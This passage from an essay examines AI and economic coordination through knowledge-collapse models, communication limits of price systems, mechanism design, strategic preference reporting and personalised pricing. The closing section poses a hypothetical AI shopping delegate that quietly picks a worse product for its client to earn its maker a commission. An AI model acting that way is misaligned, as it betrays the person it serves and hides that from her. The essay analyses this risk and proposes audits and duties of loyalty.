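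*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, gives some theoretical support for using many specialised systems. In its model of AI systems that combine what people know, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. In the same model, a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across different environments. A planner might want rapid updates to keep up with news such as the cancelled kiln booking, so it could have to choose between staying current and learning reliably.

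### When good advice reduces learning

The support company's AI learned from people who had learned the job without it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if good AI advice later discourages people from learning.

A doctor needs general knowledge of a disease and particular knowledge of her patient, and she gains some of both by studying a difficult case. She benefits directly from treating the patient better, but almost all the benefit of what she adds to general knowledge goes to other doctors. An AI system that gives accurate advice about the patient removes much of her reason to study the case. Her decisions may improve today, but other doctors learn less from her work.

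The model measures general knowledge by its *precision*, which is higher when people's typical error is smaller. Let X be the present stock of general knowledge, *c* what people's learning adds, and *d* the uncertainty that arises as the world changes. The next period's stock is

1/(1/(X + *c*) + *d*).

If X and *c* are both 5 and *d* is 0.1, the stock stays at 5. If AI reduces *c* to 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next period and would settle at about 3.6 if *c* stayed the same. But general knowledge also makes studying a particular case worthwhile. As the stock falls, people study less, so *c* falls again and the stock declines further.

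The decline eventually stops if the *elasticity* of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, is below 4. Above 4, general knowledge disappears. When the stock of general knowledge is close to zero, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people choose only halves, so it eventually exceeds the effort needed and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, the effort people choose falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the stock.

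Above that line, sufficiently accurate AI causes general knowledge to collapse, however much of it a society starts with. Below it, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't cause this collapse. In both cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that welfare starts to fall once the advice is accurate enough.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this elasticity. If it were above 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by more than a third. That seems unlikely in medicine, where training is compulsory, but more plausible for a hobby or an optional skill at work.

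The critique also objects to the basic model's assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. This assumption is already wrong for mathematics, where, as Thinking Machines notes, AI is solving long-standing problems on its own. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of the model in which AI makes discoveries. In that version, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

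*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites some evidence of the effect, a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline leaves less for others to learn from, but doesn't show that programmers themselves know less. The support workers who stayed faster during outages had apparently learned from AI.

The results for their most skilled colleagues are more concerning. These workers followed more of the suggestions over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the system may therefore have fewer original solutions to learn from. They found no decline in the system's usefulness during the study, but the study was fairly short. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also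 finds signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the remedy that follows from the model. AI agents would stop giving advice temporarily so that general knowledge could be rebuilt, and the accuracy of their advice would then be permanently limited. A doctor would get deliberately worse advice about today's patient for the benefit of future ones, which few patients would accept. In the model, more effective sharing of what people learn also protects general knowledge, without making the advice worse. A central system could go further and pay some kiln operators to work without its advice, so that it continued to receive knowledge it had not supplied.

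## How much information coordination needs and how much prices save

A planner that had copied the kiln operator's skill and modelled everybody's wants would still have to learn of changes, such as tonight's cancelled booking, and tell people how to respond. Hayek thought that prices did this with remarkably few messages. But he never measured how much communication they saved, and he compared them only with a central board that received everyone's knowledge. Later economists asked whether some other system could coordinate people with less information than prices require.

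### Two neighbours and one heater

*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) explains the question with one object and two people. Suppose Fay and Gil each value a heater at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each knows only their own value. The heater should go to whoever values it more, or to either of them if they tie.

If both report their values, they send four *bits*, or yes-or-no answers, two each. But two bits are enough. Fay says whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and Gil then decides who gets the heater. If she says "low", he takes it unless his value is 0. If she says "high", he takes it only if his value is 3. One bit can't be enough, because one of them would never speak.

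The saving comes from leaving out facts that don't affect the result. Neither of them mentions a price, but somebody listening could work one out:

| Fay says | Gil gives the heater to | Fay's possible values | Gil's possible values | A price that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fay | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Himself | 0 or 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 |
| High | Fay | 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| High | Himself | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 |

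In each row, the person who gets the heater values it at or above the price, and the other person values it at or below the price. So both would accept the result if the heater were on sale at that price.

### Counting the numbers in a whole economy

Starting in 1960, Hurwicz developed a general way to compare economic systems by the messages they use. In his framework, participants who know only their own circumstances send messages, and a rule turns these into an allocation. According to *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013), his basic examples were a market in which prices adjust and a command system in which everyone reports everything to a planner.

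One way to compare such systems is to imagine an all-knowing announcer who has to prove to an outsider that a plan is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The announcer publishes a message, each person accepts or rejects it using only what they know about themselves, and the proof succeeds if everybody accepts. In a price system, the message is the prices and everyone's trades, and a person accepts if she can't afford anything she would like better.

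Suppose 1,000 people trade 30 goods. Only relative prices matter, so 29 numbers describe all the prices. Each person's trades take 29 numbers, because her budget determines the thirtieth. The last person's trades follow from everyone else's, so the whole message has 29 + (999 × 29) = 29,000 numbers. All but 29 of these describe who trades what, which any plan would have to specify. Even a crude account of everyone's preferences, with one number for each good and one for each pair of goods, would take 465 numbers per person, or 465,000 in total.

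Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974), proved that under certain conditions no system can verify that an allocation is efficient using fewer numbers than competitive pricing does. James Jordan (1982) proved that competitive pricing is the only system that achieves this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than if they had refused to trade.

The economy has to be *convex*, meaning that people can buy goods in any quantity, anyone who is equally happy with two baskets likes a mixture of them at least as much, and production has no economies of scale. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) covers economies with production under these conditions. *On the Informational Requirements of Decentralized...* (2004) finds that, with economies of scale, Lerner's rule of pricing at marginal cost is informationally efficient wherever it leads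 to an efficient result.

The proofs also need a rule against packing several numbers into one. Otherwise, someone could send 0.19 and 0.99 as the single number 0.1999 by alternating their digits. But 0.2000 stands for 0.20 and 0.00, so a tiny error in transmission could turn 0.99 into 0.00. Mount and Reiter excluded such tricks by requiring messages to vary smoothly with people's circumstances. Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that their result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he found most appealing, but not under others.

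*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses the result to defend markets, but accepts that it is "a dimension-counting theorem" with a narrow role. The theorem makes Hayek's claim precise, but it supports prices more than it supports markets, because Lange's planning board could announce the same 29 prices as a market. The theorem also counts only the final message, not the work of finding the right prices, and it takes the list of goods as given, so it doesn't address Hayek's other argument, about discovery.

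It also assumes that people answer honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) found in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* that a system generally needs more communication when people answer in their own interest. The increase isn't always large. Economists have designed systems that handle incentives with the minimum number of messages for some important problems involving public goods, according to *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems* (2026).

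### Why every efficient plan contains prices

Many real goods don't fit a convex economy. Nobody can buy a third of a kiln, and a radio licence for one city may be worth much more to a company that also holds a neighbouring city's licence. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) drops both the convexity assumption and the smoothness rule. It defines efficiency as the greatest total value in money, so Cleo's small pension would still count against her.

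They proved that any exchange of messages that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, as Fay and Gil's did. Their proof starts with a conversation that has ended in an efficient allocation. Fay could have said the same things with different preferences, and so could Gil. Each spoke only from their own knowledge, so any preferences that fit what Fay said could occur together with any that fit what Gil said, and the allocation must be efficient for every combination.

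We can now give the chosen allocation a price of zero. For each alternative, we set Fay's price at the most she could gain by switching to it under any of her possible preferences, and we set Gil's the same way. Neither of them then wants to switch. Their two prices for an alternative can't add up to more than zero, because otherwise some combination of their possible preferences would make that alternative better than the chosen allocation. A seller would therefore earn nothing extra by switching.

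Unlike shop prices, these prices can differ from person to person and apply to whole bundles of goods, and nobody has to pay them. A planner that found an efficient plan by questioning everybody and then gave the goods away would still have enough information to calculate them, much as a production plan has shadow prices. The theorem therefore shows that a system starting without knowledge of people's wants can't find an efficient plan by learning less than a set of prices. It doesn't show that a society needs markets, or even price tags. Sandbu's planner could learn much more than a set of prices, but it would still need the information they contain.

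### A billion bundles

The number of prices can be enormous. Thirty different items can form 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 bundles. Someone whose value for each item depends on what else she gets might have a separate value for every bundle, whereas a shop's price list for the same items has 30 numbers.

Nisan and Segal proved that no set of questions avoids this in general. In the hardest case, every way of dividing the items between Fay and Gil is equally good. Whatever Fay gains from a bundle, Gil loses by giving it up, so the only price that fits each bundle is its exact value to her. To confirm that no division is better, the two must therefore reveal a price for every bundle, which fully describes Fay's preferences.

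Accepting a worse result may not reduce the communication needed by much. Selling all 30 items as a single lot to whichever of the two buyers values it more guarantees at least half of the greatest possible value. Guaranteeing any more than half takes at least 155 million bits, or about 67 days of non-stop typing at the speed Nisan and Segal assume. For 40 items, they calculate 164 years.

They wrote that no human or machine could communicate a billion numbers. A laptop can now store that many, so machines can handle 30 items. But each new item doubles the total, and 60 items would need more than a billion billion numbers. With 30 items, the difficulty is that Fay has never thought about most of the bundles.

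### When a price for each item is enough

Pricing each good separately can fail when goods come in large pieces and are worth more together. Suppose one block of steel and one of copper are for sale. A heater workshop would pay 3 for both but has no use for either alone. A boatyard would pay 2 for one block of either metal to use as ballast. The workshop should get both blocks. But each block must cost at least 2 to keep the boatyard from buying one, and the workshop won't pay 4 for both, so no separate prices for steel and copper produce the right result. The seller could solve this by selling the blocks only as a pair, for 2.50.

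If the seller could cut the blocks, ordinary prices would work again. At 1.50 a block, the workshop could buy half of each, worth 1.50 to it, and the boatyard could buy the other two halves for ballast, worth 2 to it. The total value would be 3.50, more than if the workshop got everything. Prices therefore work much better for goods that belong together, such as bread and butter, when people can buy them in small amounts.

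Knowing in advance what kind of preferences people have can reduce the communication dramatically. For two people and 30 items, Nisan and Segal's results give these minimums for finding the best division:

| What everyone knows about the preferences | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| An extra item never makes a bundle worth less | 1,073,741,823 |
| An item also adds less value the more a person already has | At least 155,117,519 |
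| The items are substitutes, so a higher price for one never reduces demand for another | 30 |
| The items are identical | 30 |

The problem in the second row takes much less information if an approximate answer is enough. Handing out the items one at a time, each to whoever would gain more value from it, guarantees at least half of the greatest possible value and takes only 60 numbers. If the items are identical, people can get very close to the best division with far fewer bits than an exact answer needs.

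Most shopping is probably closer to the last two rows than to the first, because few people have a billion unrelated preferences about groceries. Radio licences, delivery routes and factory equipment are harder because their value often depends on the whole combination. Firms handle some of these combinations through the internal planning that Kirzner saw in every firm, and an AI system that found good combinations would be useful with or without a market.

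### What a preference model could leave unasked

The theorems assume that people's preferences are private when the questions begin. A preference model changes this starting point. As Nisan and Segal observe, if everyone already knew the preferences, they could choose the best allocation without communicating.

An imperfect model could still make most questions unnecessary. Suppose it estimates that a heater is worth 8 to 12 to Ada, 5 to 9 to Ben and 3 to 4.5 to Cleo. If there are two heaters, they should go to Ada and Ben, and nobody has to answer any questions. If there is only one, the choice is between Ada and Ben. Ada can be asked whether she would pay 9, and Ben needs to answer a question only if she says no.

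A system can save bits without saving people's time. Suppose a model predicts a person's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each prediction has a 95% chance of being right. Corrections to all 1,000 would fit into about 286 bits, because most of the predictions are right. But the person would have to read all the predictions to find the 50 or so mistakes. To save her time, a system must show her only the predictions it estimates to be both doubtful and important, so it will miss mistakes in predictions it rates as nearly certain. If a heater is really worth 11 to Cleo, who has just lost her central heating, the model in the previous example will never check its prediction with her.

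Prices offer an easy way to catch such mistakes. The model could act as the all-knowing announcer by proposing prices and a purchase for each person, and people could accept or choose something else. One round is enough if the model is right. If it is wrong about Cleo, she sees a heater on sale for much less than 11 and asks for one. The model does the searching that took the shopkeeper several attempts. This seems better than letting the model decide alone, at least where a price for each item can work.

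A model of a household can also answer many rounds of questions without tiring anyone. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* finds that systems in which everyone reports once, at the same time, can need vastly more communication than systems in which people respond to each other over several rounds. A planner that collected one annual form from each household would face this problem. A planner with a model of each household could ask the model hundreds of follow-up questions, though the answers would be only as accurate as the model.

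Auction researchers have started to test this for bundles. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues (2025) put a language model between each bidder and the auction. The proxy questions its bidder in ordinary language and estimates values for bundles they haven't discussed. In simulated auctions, the best design was nearly efficient with a fifth as many questions as an established method. This is consistent with Nisan and Segal's limits, which apply to the worst case and to guaranteed results. They also proved that the average case is just as bad for some probability distributions, but didn't claim that those distributions are realistic. How well proxies work will depend on how predictable real bidders are, and a simulated bidder's values may be much more definite than Fay's.

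### Faster computers and the limits on communication

These limits don't depend on computing speed. An infinitely fast computer still couldn't work out what Fay thinks of a bundle without some indication from her or her records. Limits on computing are separate and apply even when a planner has all the data.

In theory, coordination can require hard computation even when it needs little communication. If each bidder in an auction wants one particular bundle, collecting the bids takes very little communication. But choosing the best set of bids that don't conflict is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have so far resisted one. The claim that such a method exists is known as P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt it, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

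In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was about *3-SAT*. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables and some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that many estimates of how hard other problems are have lost their support, though they may still be true.

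One of these estimates, of the time needed to find the largest *clique* in a network, matters for auctions. A clique is a group whose members are all linked to one another. If the members are bids, and links join bids that don't conflict, the largest clique is the largest set of bids an auctioneer can accept together. Researchers can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that finding this set takes exponential time in the number of bids. The problem is still NP-complete, and Fortnow stresses that the new algorithm doesn't extend to NP problems in general.

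The main hardness result for market equilibrium doesn't depend on the hypothesis. In 2009, Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding equilibrium prices is *PPAD-complete*, even in markets where people value each good separately and value each extra unit less. PPAD is a family of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. The result is evidence of difficulty only if no such method exists, which the October proof leaves open. Fast methods already exist for markets where each extra unit of a good is always worth the same to a person.

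The difficulty of computing equilibria is an awkward argument against planning because it also applies to markets. If no computer can find an economy's equilibrium prices quickly, there is little reason to expect shoppers and firms to find them quickly by trial and error. The market may then stay some way from equilibrium, and a planner would only need to do better than that.

The refutation won't help a planner in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow likewise expects it will never beat the programs people already use. Those programs are often good enough. Nisan and Segal reported in 2006 that software could find the best set of bids for hundreds of items, and a nearly best set for thousands. In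 Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that "we are running out of examples" of real problems that still need P = NP. Salerno's argument that no mind could compare all the ways of combining resources therefore looks weaker, since planners, like firms, can use a very good plan without proving it is the best.

*Crisis without Collapse* argues that faster computers would still leave planners with stale data and too many contingencies. A heater delivered today in a cold spell is a different good from one delivered in July. If planners distinguished 30 goods by 365 delivery dates and 10 kinds of weather, they would have 109,500 goods to value. But real markets don't quote most of those prices either. Shops adjust the price of heaters when the weather turns, and a planner could also revise its plan. The objection about stale data is stronger because,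 as Pirrong argued, ending trade also ends the data it produces.

### When every customer sends an agent

AI can also create a shortage of communication where there was none. Strange Loop Canon simulated a marketplace in which customers look for contractors. Some jobs were easy to describe, such as putting up a television, and others were hard to describe, such as repairing a historic staircase. Each customer had hidden weights for six qualities of a contractor. The platform tried to infer these weights from either a standard form or a free-text description that software interpreted, and then either let customers search for themselves or matched them centrally.

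Using AI to interpret the descriptions improved the matches. Most of the gain came from extracting more information from messy text. Follow-up questions added surprisingly little, though different prompts might have changed this. Better information also made central matching more attractive. Central matching did better when each contact took a lot of attention, because it needed fewer contacts, but customers could do better by searching when contacts took little.

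When every customer had an agent that could write to contractors, contractors received five times as many requests, and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. *Net welfare*, the value of the matches minus the costs of finding them, fell by 88%. Each agent gained by sending one more message, but all the messages competed for the same contractors' attention. Adding a price system that let agents show how strongly they wanted a contractor recovered most of the loss.

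Prices helped partly by reducing how many agents had to contact one another. If every pair among 1,000 agents negotiates, that takes 499,500 conversations, but each agent needs to look at a posted price only once. This is close to Hayek's argument that prices reduce how much information each person needs. Prices also made agents choose which contractors to pursue, much as charging for job applications might make people choose which jobs to apply for.

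The figures depend on the rules of the simulation. If contractors had answered as many requests as before, a fivefold increase in requests would have cut the response rate to about 10%, not 2%, so the simulated congestion must also have reduced how many they answered. Real contractors might hire help, or have their own AI sort the requests. A limit on messages might have worked as well as a price, and would not have favoured customers with more money. The simulation also gave every customer complete preferences from the start, so it couldn't test whether prices help people work out what they want.

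A central planner with a model of every customer would avoid crowded inboxes, because it could compare the models without anyone having to send messages. It would still have to ask people about doubtful cases and ration whatever many people wanted at once. If customers could get the best contractor by sounding more desperate, the descriptions used for matching would soon become less reliable.

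## Whether people would reveal their preferences truthfully

People can influence a system that matches them by their descriptions, for example by sounding desperate. They can also influence a system that infers their wants from behaviour by behaving differently.

Suppose a planner has two heaters and preference models of Ada, Ben and Cleo, who value a heater at 10, 7 and 4. The planner gives the heaters to the two people with the highest inferred values and charges each of them that value. Ada pays 10, which is all the heater is worth to her, so she gains nothing. But if she spends a few months shopping like somebody who would pay only 5, the model will infer 5. She will still get a heater, because 5 is more than Cleo's 4, and she will pay half as much. The planner's estimate will be as wrong as if she had lied, even though nobody asked her anything.

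If Ben does the same, heaters will appear in the data to be worth only about 5 to the people who want them most, and the planner may order too few. Giving the heaters away would instead reward people for exaggerating their need.

### Charging for the harm to others

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule* removes Ada's reason to pretend. The heaters go to the people whose reported values add up to the most, and each person pays the amount that the others lose because she takes part. Without Ada, Ben and Cleo would get the heaters, which are worth 11 to them in total. With her, Ben gets one worth 7 and Cleo gets nothing. The others lose 4 in total, so Ada pays 4. Ben also pays 4, because Cleo would otherwise have had his heater, and Cleo pays nothing.

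Ada's report determines whether she gets a heater, but not what she pays. If she reports 5, she still pays 4. If she reports 3, she loses a heater worth 10 to her that she could have had for 4. If Cleo reports 8, she gets a heater instead of Ben, but pays 7 for something worth 4 to her. Each person does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report.

A planner could apply the same rule to inferred values by charging Ada based on its models of Ben and Cleo. She would then have no reason to disguise her tastes, as long as the planner never used her profile to set her current or future prices.

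The rule also works for collective decisions. Suppose the waterworks is worth 2 to each of two residents and would cost the guesthouse owner 10. The rule rejects it, and the owner pays 4, the total the other two lose. She may resent paying to keep her livelihood, and she must have the money. The rule is vulnerable to collusion. If the two supporters agree to report 11 each, the waterworks goes ahead and neither pays anything, because either report alone would outweigh her 10. AI delegates could make such agreements easier to arrange.

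### A mediator that bluffs for its clients

Economists developed a general theory of these incentives partly because of the calculation debate. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) recalls that economists could use price theory to show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under some conditions, but not to rule out that a socialist economy could do equally well. He credits Hurwicz with the pivotal step in 1972, when he asked what incentive people have to communicate what they know.

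The theory's main tool is the *revelation principle*: whatever people achieve in *equilibrium* under one set of rules, they could also achieve by reporting honestly to a trustworthy mediator. In equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

Suppose Ada values an item at 10, and the shopkeeper charges customers whatever they offer. Her best offer is 5. A mediator could ask what the item is worth to her, work out that she should offer 5, and make that offer for her. She has no reason to lie to the mediator, because a lie could only change the offer, and no other offer would get her a better result.

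This mediator is much like a loyal AI delegate. Ada can be frank with it because it bluffs on her behalf, but the shopkeeper still receives 5 and learns no more than before. The principle is useful mainly for proving what can't be done. If no system that gives people reason to be honest can achieve a result, then no more complicated system in which people choose their messages strategically can achieve it either.

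The mediator must keep reports confidential and use them only as promised. The principle also assumes that people can work out their best strategy. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* points out that when people can't work out which lie to tell, some rules that allow profitable lies do better than any truthful rule. Capable delegates might find the lie for them, which would remove that advantage.

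### Voting for a second choice

For votes, the limit on honesty is severe. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite two years later, considered rules that pick one winner from three or more options without using chance. Voters may rank the options in any order. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that every such rule has at least one of these defects:

- One particular voter always gets her favourite.
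- Some option can never win.
- A voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her ranking.

An example from Conitzer and Walsh can be applied to the valley. Three residents vote on whether to build a large waterworks, a small one or none, and ties go to the larger option. One votes for the large waterworks and another for the small one. The third, the guesthouse owner, prefers none to small and small to large. If she votes honestly, the three options tie and the large waterworks wins. If she votes for the small one, it wins by two votes to one.

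Gibbard's proof covers any procedure in which people's choices of action determine the outcome, so it isn't limited to ballots. A system that inferred rankings from conversations would reward the guesthouse owner for talking like a supporter of the small waterworks, and a loyal voting delegate would simply vote that way for her. (Arrow's theorem raises a separate difficulty, which remains even if everyone is honest.)

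Conitzer and Walsh also note that when voters strategically abandon an option because they expect it to lose, nobody finds out how popular it was. People who know less about the other voters also vote less effectively. Good delegates for everyone might reduce that inequality, but it could grow if some people had much better delegates than others.

A decision rule can give people no reason to lie when their preferences fit on a single line. Suppose residents disagree only about the size of the waterworks, and each likes a size less the further it is from her favourite. Their favourites are 20, 50 and 90, and the council builds the middle one, 50. The resident who wants 20 can't lower the result by claiming to want 0, and claiming more than 50 would raise it. But most disputes also involve things like noise, jobs and compensation, and a detailed preference model would include these, so preferences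 would no longer fit on a single line.

The theorem doesn't apply to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, because the rule assumes that everyone prefers to pay less, which excludes some rankings. Choosing one ballot at random also gives voters no reason to lie, though few councils would accept it. Under other rules, a successful manipulation might be too hard to compute. For instant-runoff voting, finding one is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in auctions. But NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and software already solves many practical auction problems, so computational difficulty seems weak protection against AI delegates.

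### The piano that Peter doesn't buy

Bargaining between two people has a separate impossibility theorem. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (Nobel Prize, 2007) gives the example of Erika, who is thinking of selling her piano to Peter. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both write down a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

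If Erika and Peter both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen. But if Erika asks for slightly more than her true value, she loses only sales that would hardly have benefited her and gets a better price in the others. Peter has the same reason to offer less than his true value. In equilibrium, Erika asks for 25 plus two-thirds of her value, and Peter offers 8.33 plus two-thirds of his. If the piano is worth 30 to her and 50 to him, she asks for 45 and he offers about 41.67, so there is no sale, even though both would have gained from one.

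Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere within a range, and that the ranges overlap. It also assumes that both people maximise their expected gain in money, that either may refuse to take part, and that nobody subsidises them.

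In the piano example, even the best procedure produces a sale only when Peter values the piano at least 25 more than Erika does. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones and account for about 16% of the possible gains.

This matters for Krier's proposal, which relies on AI making negotiation almost free, because Erika and Peter already negotiate for free. Krier's safeguards against holdouts might discourage some bluffing, but two loyal delegates will still miss some good deals if both can walk away.

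A planner could instead subsidise the sale, but the subsidy would have to be as large on average as all the gains from perfect trading. It could also compel people to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work showing that honest and efficient procedures then exist without a subsidy, but that some people can expect to lose from them. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the assumption about money also matters, because efficient trade is sometimes possible if what people would pay depends on how rich they are.

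### Evidence that nobody can fake

If an AI system could observe what the piano was worth to each person, neither would have a secret to exploit, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem about votes wouldn't apply either if a system could read everybody's ranking directly.

Partial evidence could be enough to guarantee a sale. If reliable data showed that the piano was worth less than 40 to Erika and more than 50 to Peter, the ranges of their possible values would no longer overlap. A fixed price of 45 would then produce a sale every time, and neither would gain by bluffing. This may be the best argument for using preference models in bargaining.

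But others could exploit the same evidence. A shopkeeper who knew that a heater was worth 10 to Ada could charge her 9.99. Current models are also far from providing evidence that people can't fake. The participants in Park and colleagues' interviews had nothing to gain by misleading the model, so the results don't show how accurate the model would be if its predictions determined what people paid.

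### One buyer among thousands

A common reply is that people gain little by lying in a large market. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) proposes a weaker standard than requiring that telling the truth always be best. A system meets it if telling the truth is best for anyone whose report doesn't affect prices, or things that work like prices, such as the score an applicant needs to get into a school.

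The gains from lying can shrink quite slowly as the number of participants grows. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) studies an electricity market in which consumers report how much they will need the next day. A consumer who reports too little gains only if her report changes the price. The most she can expect to gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so it falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many participants.

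*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that such guarantees cover one person at a time and assume that she will settle for a nearly optimal strategy. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper who could save a penny by spending an hour on a deception, but less so for software that could do the same for millions of clients with almost no effort.

A large market also doesn't discourage misreporting when each person has her own price. If the planner charges Ada her inferred value, she gains by appearing to value a heater at only 5, as long as 5 is enough to get one, and she gains just as much with a million other buyers as with a few. People have less reason to misreport in a large market when everybody faces the same price, so a planner with detailed profiles has a reason not to use them to set individual prices.

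### Behaviour that is costly to change

Data that a system gathers passively may also be harder to fake than an answer on a form, because Ada would have to change how she lives. In *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025), a seller charges two groups different prices but can't observe who belongs to which. Members of the group that pays more can pass as members of the other with a known amount of effort. The seller discourages this by keeping the price difference below the value of that effort. If passing as a pensioner would take Ada effort worth 3, the seller can charge her nearly 3 more than it charges Cleo. AI could reduce the effort, since an agent could spend months browsing as if Ada were poor.

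Computer scientists study a similar problem called *strategic classification*, in which people change the information a program has about them to get a better decision, such as approval for a loan. Suppose an agency gives a heater worth 10 to any household with a need score of at least 50, and adding a point to one's score takes effort worth 1. Households with true scores from 40 to 49 will then make themselves look needy enough to qualify. The agency can exclude them by raising the threshold to 60. But Cleo, whose true score is 52, must then put in effort worth 8 to get a heater that the agency meant her to have. If each point takes her effort worth 2, because she is ill or has no computer, qualifying would take more effort than the heater is worth, so she will go without.

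People change their behaviour to steer algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 750 people used a music player built for the study. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the other half. Participants told that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time.

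Nearly half said they did this sort of thing on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that the platform wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Most of these people were probably trying to help the algorithm serve them, not to take anything from anyone else. But Cen and colleagues argue that data gathered under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another. A record of Cleo's listening or shopping could therefore become less reliable once she learned that a ministry was using it to ration heaters.

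### Prices for one person

Charging Ada her inferred value is a form of *personalised pricing*, in which a seller uses data about customers to charge them different prices. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller who learns from friendships. If two friends often discuss a new game and one pays a high price for it, the seller concludes that the other would too. Friends who both want the game badly may therefore stop discussing it online.

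Buyers who try to hide their tastes can end up worse off than if they hadn't tried. They lose the benefit of the conversation, and the seller expects some people to hide their tastes and adjusts its prices accordingly. The seller's revenue falls only slightly when buyers know what it is doing.

Recent laws rely mainly on disclosure. Under a directive adopted in 2019, online sellers in the European Union must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to state next to such a price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Neither law bans personalised pricing, and if Lin and colleagues' model is right, notices alone won't do much to discourage it.

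Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, found that an AI delegate can reveal what a customer would pay, even though it stands between her and the seller. In their simulation, an AI agent shopped for headphones for an imaginary customer, and another model read the conversation and estimated the most she would pay. Her true maximum was one of six values, from $50 to $500.

Some agents received no budget, only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who often takes long flights. For these agents, the estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar of true value, with a typical error of $48. When agents received a budget and an instruction to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar, with a typical error of $92. Removing all personal details from the transcripts made little difference, because the agents' questions and reactions to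 prices still revealed information about the customer's true value.

The researchers invented the customers and wrote each description to suggest a particular level of spending, so real people might be harder to read. But the result suggests that a delegate that understands its client more fully, and so serves her better, may also reveal more about her through its shopping. Alavi and Nozari suggest hiding customers behind an anonymous intermediary or pooling their requests, which would protect them but make the service less personalised.

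Keeping one person's preferences secret can also be necessary to keep another person honest. Myerson describes a plan for mediating a sale under which an eager seller gains nothing by pretending to be reluctant. But if the seller first learns that the buyer is eager, pretending raises his expected profit from 50 to about 67.

### Whether a delegate is loyal

A delegate can also work for someone other than its client. Suppose Ada's delegate finds two heaters. The first would leave her 3 better off. The second would leave her only 2 better off but would earn the delegate's maker a commission of 1.50. The maker would prefer the delegate to buy the second, and Ada might be pleased with it and never see the first.

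A customer whose delegate might favour sellers has a reason to hide things from it. If she admits that she would pay 10, it may find her something for 9.90. The revelation principle makes honesty safe only if the mediator keeps its promises, and customers may find a disloyal delegate as hard to spot as the weaker negotiators in Project Deal. A delegate funded by subscriptions has less reason to favour sellers than one funded by commissions, but customers would still need audits or a legal duty of loyalty to be confident that it was loyal.

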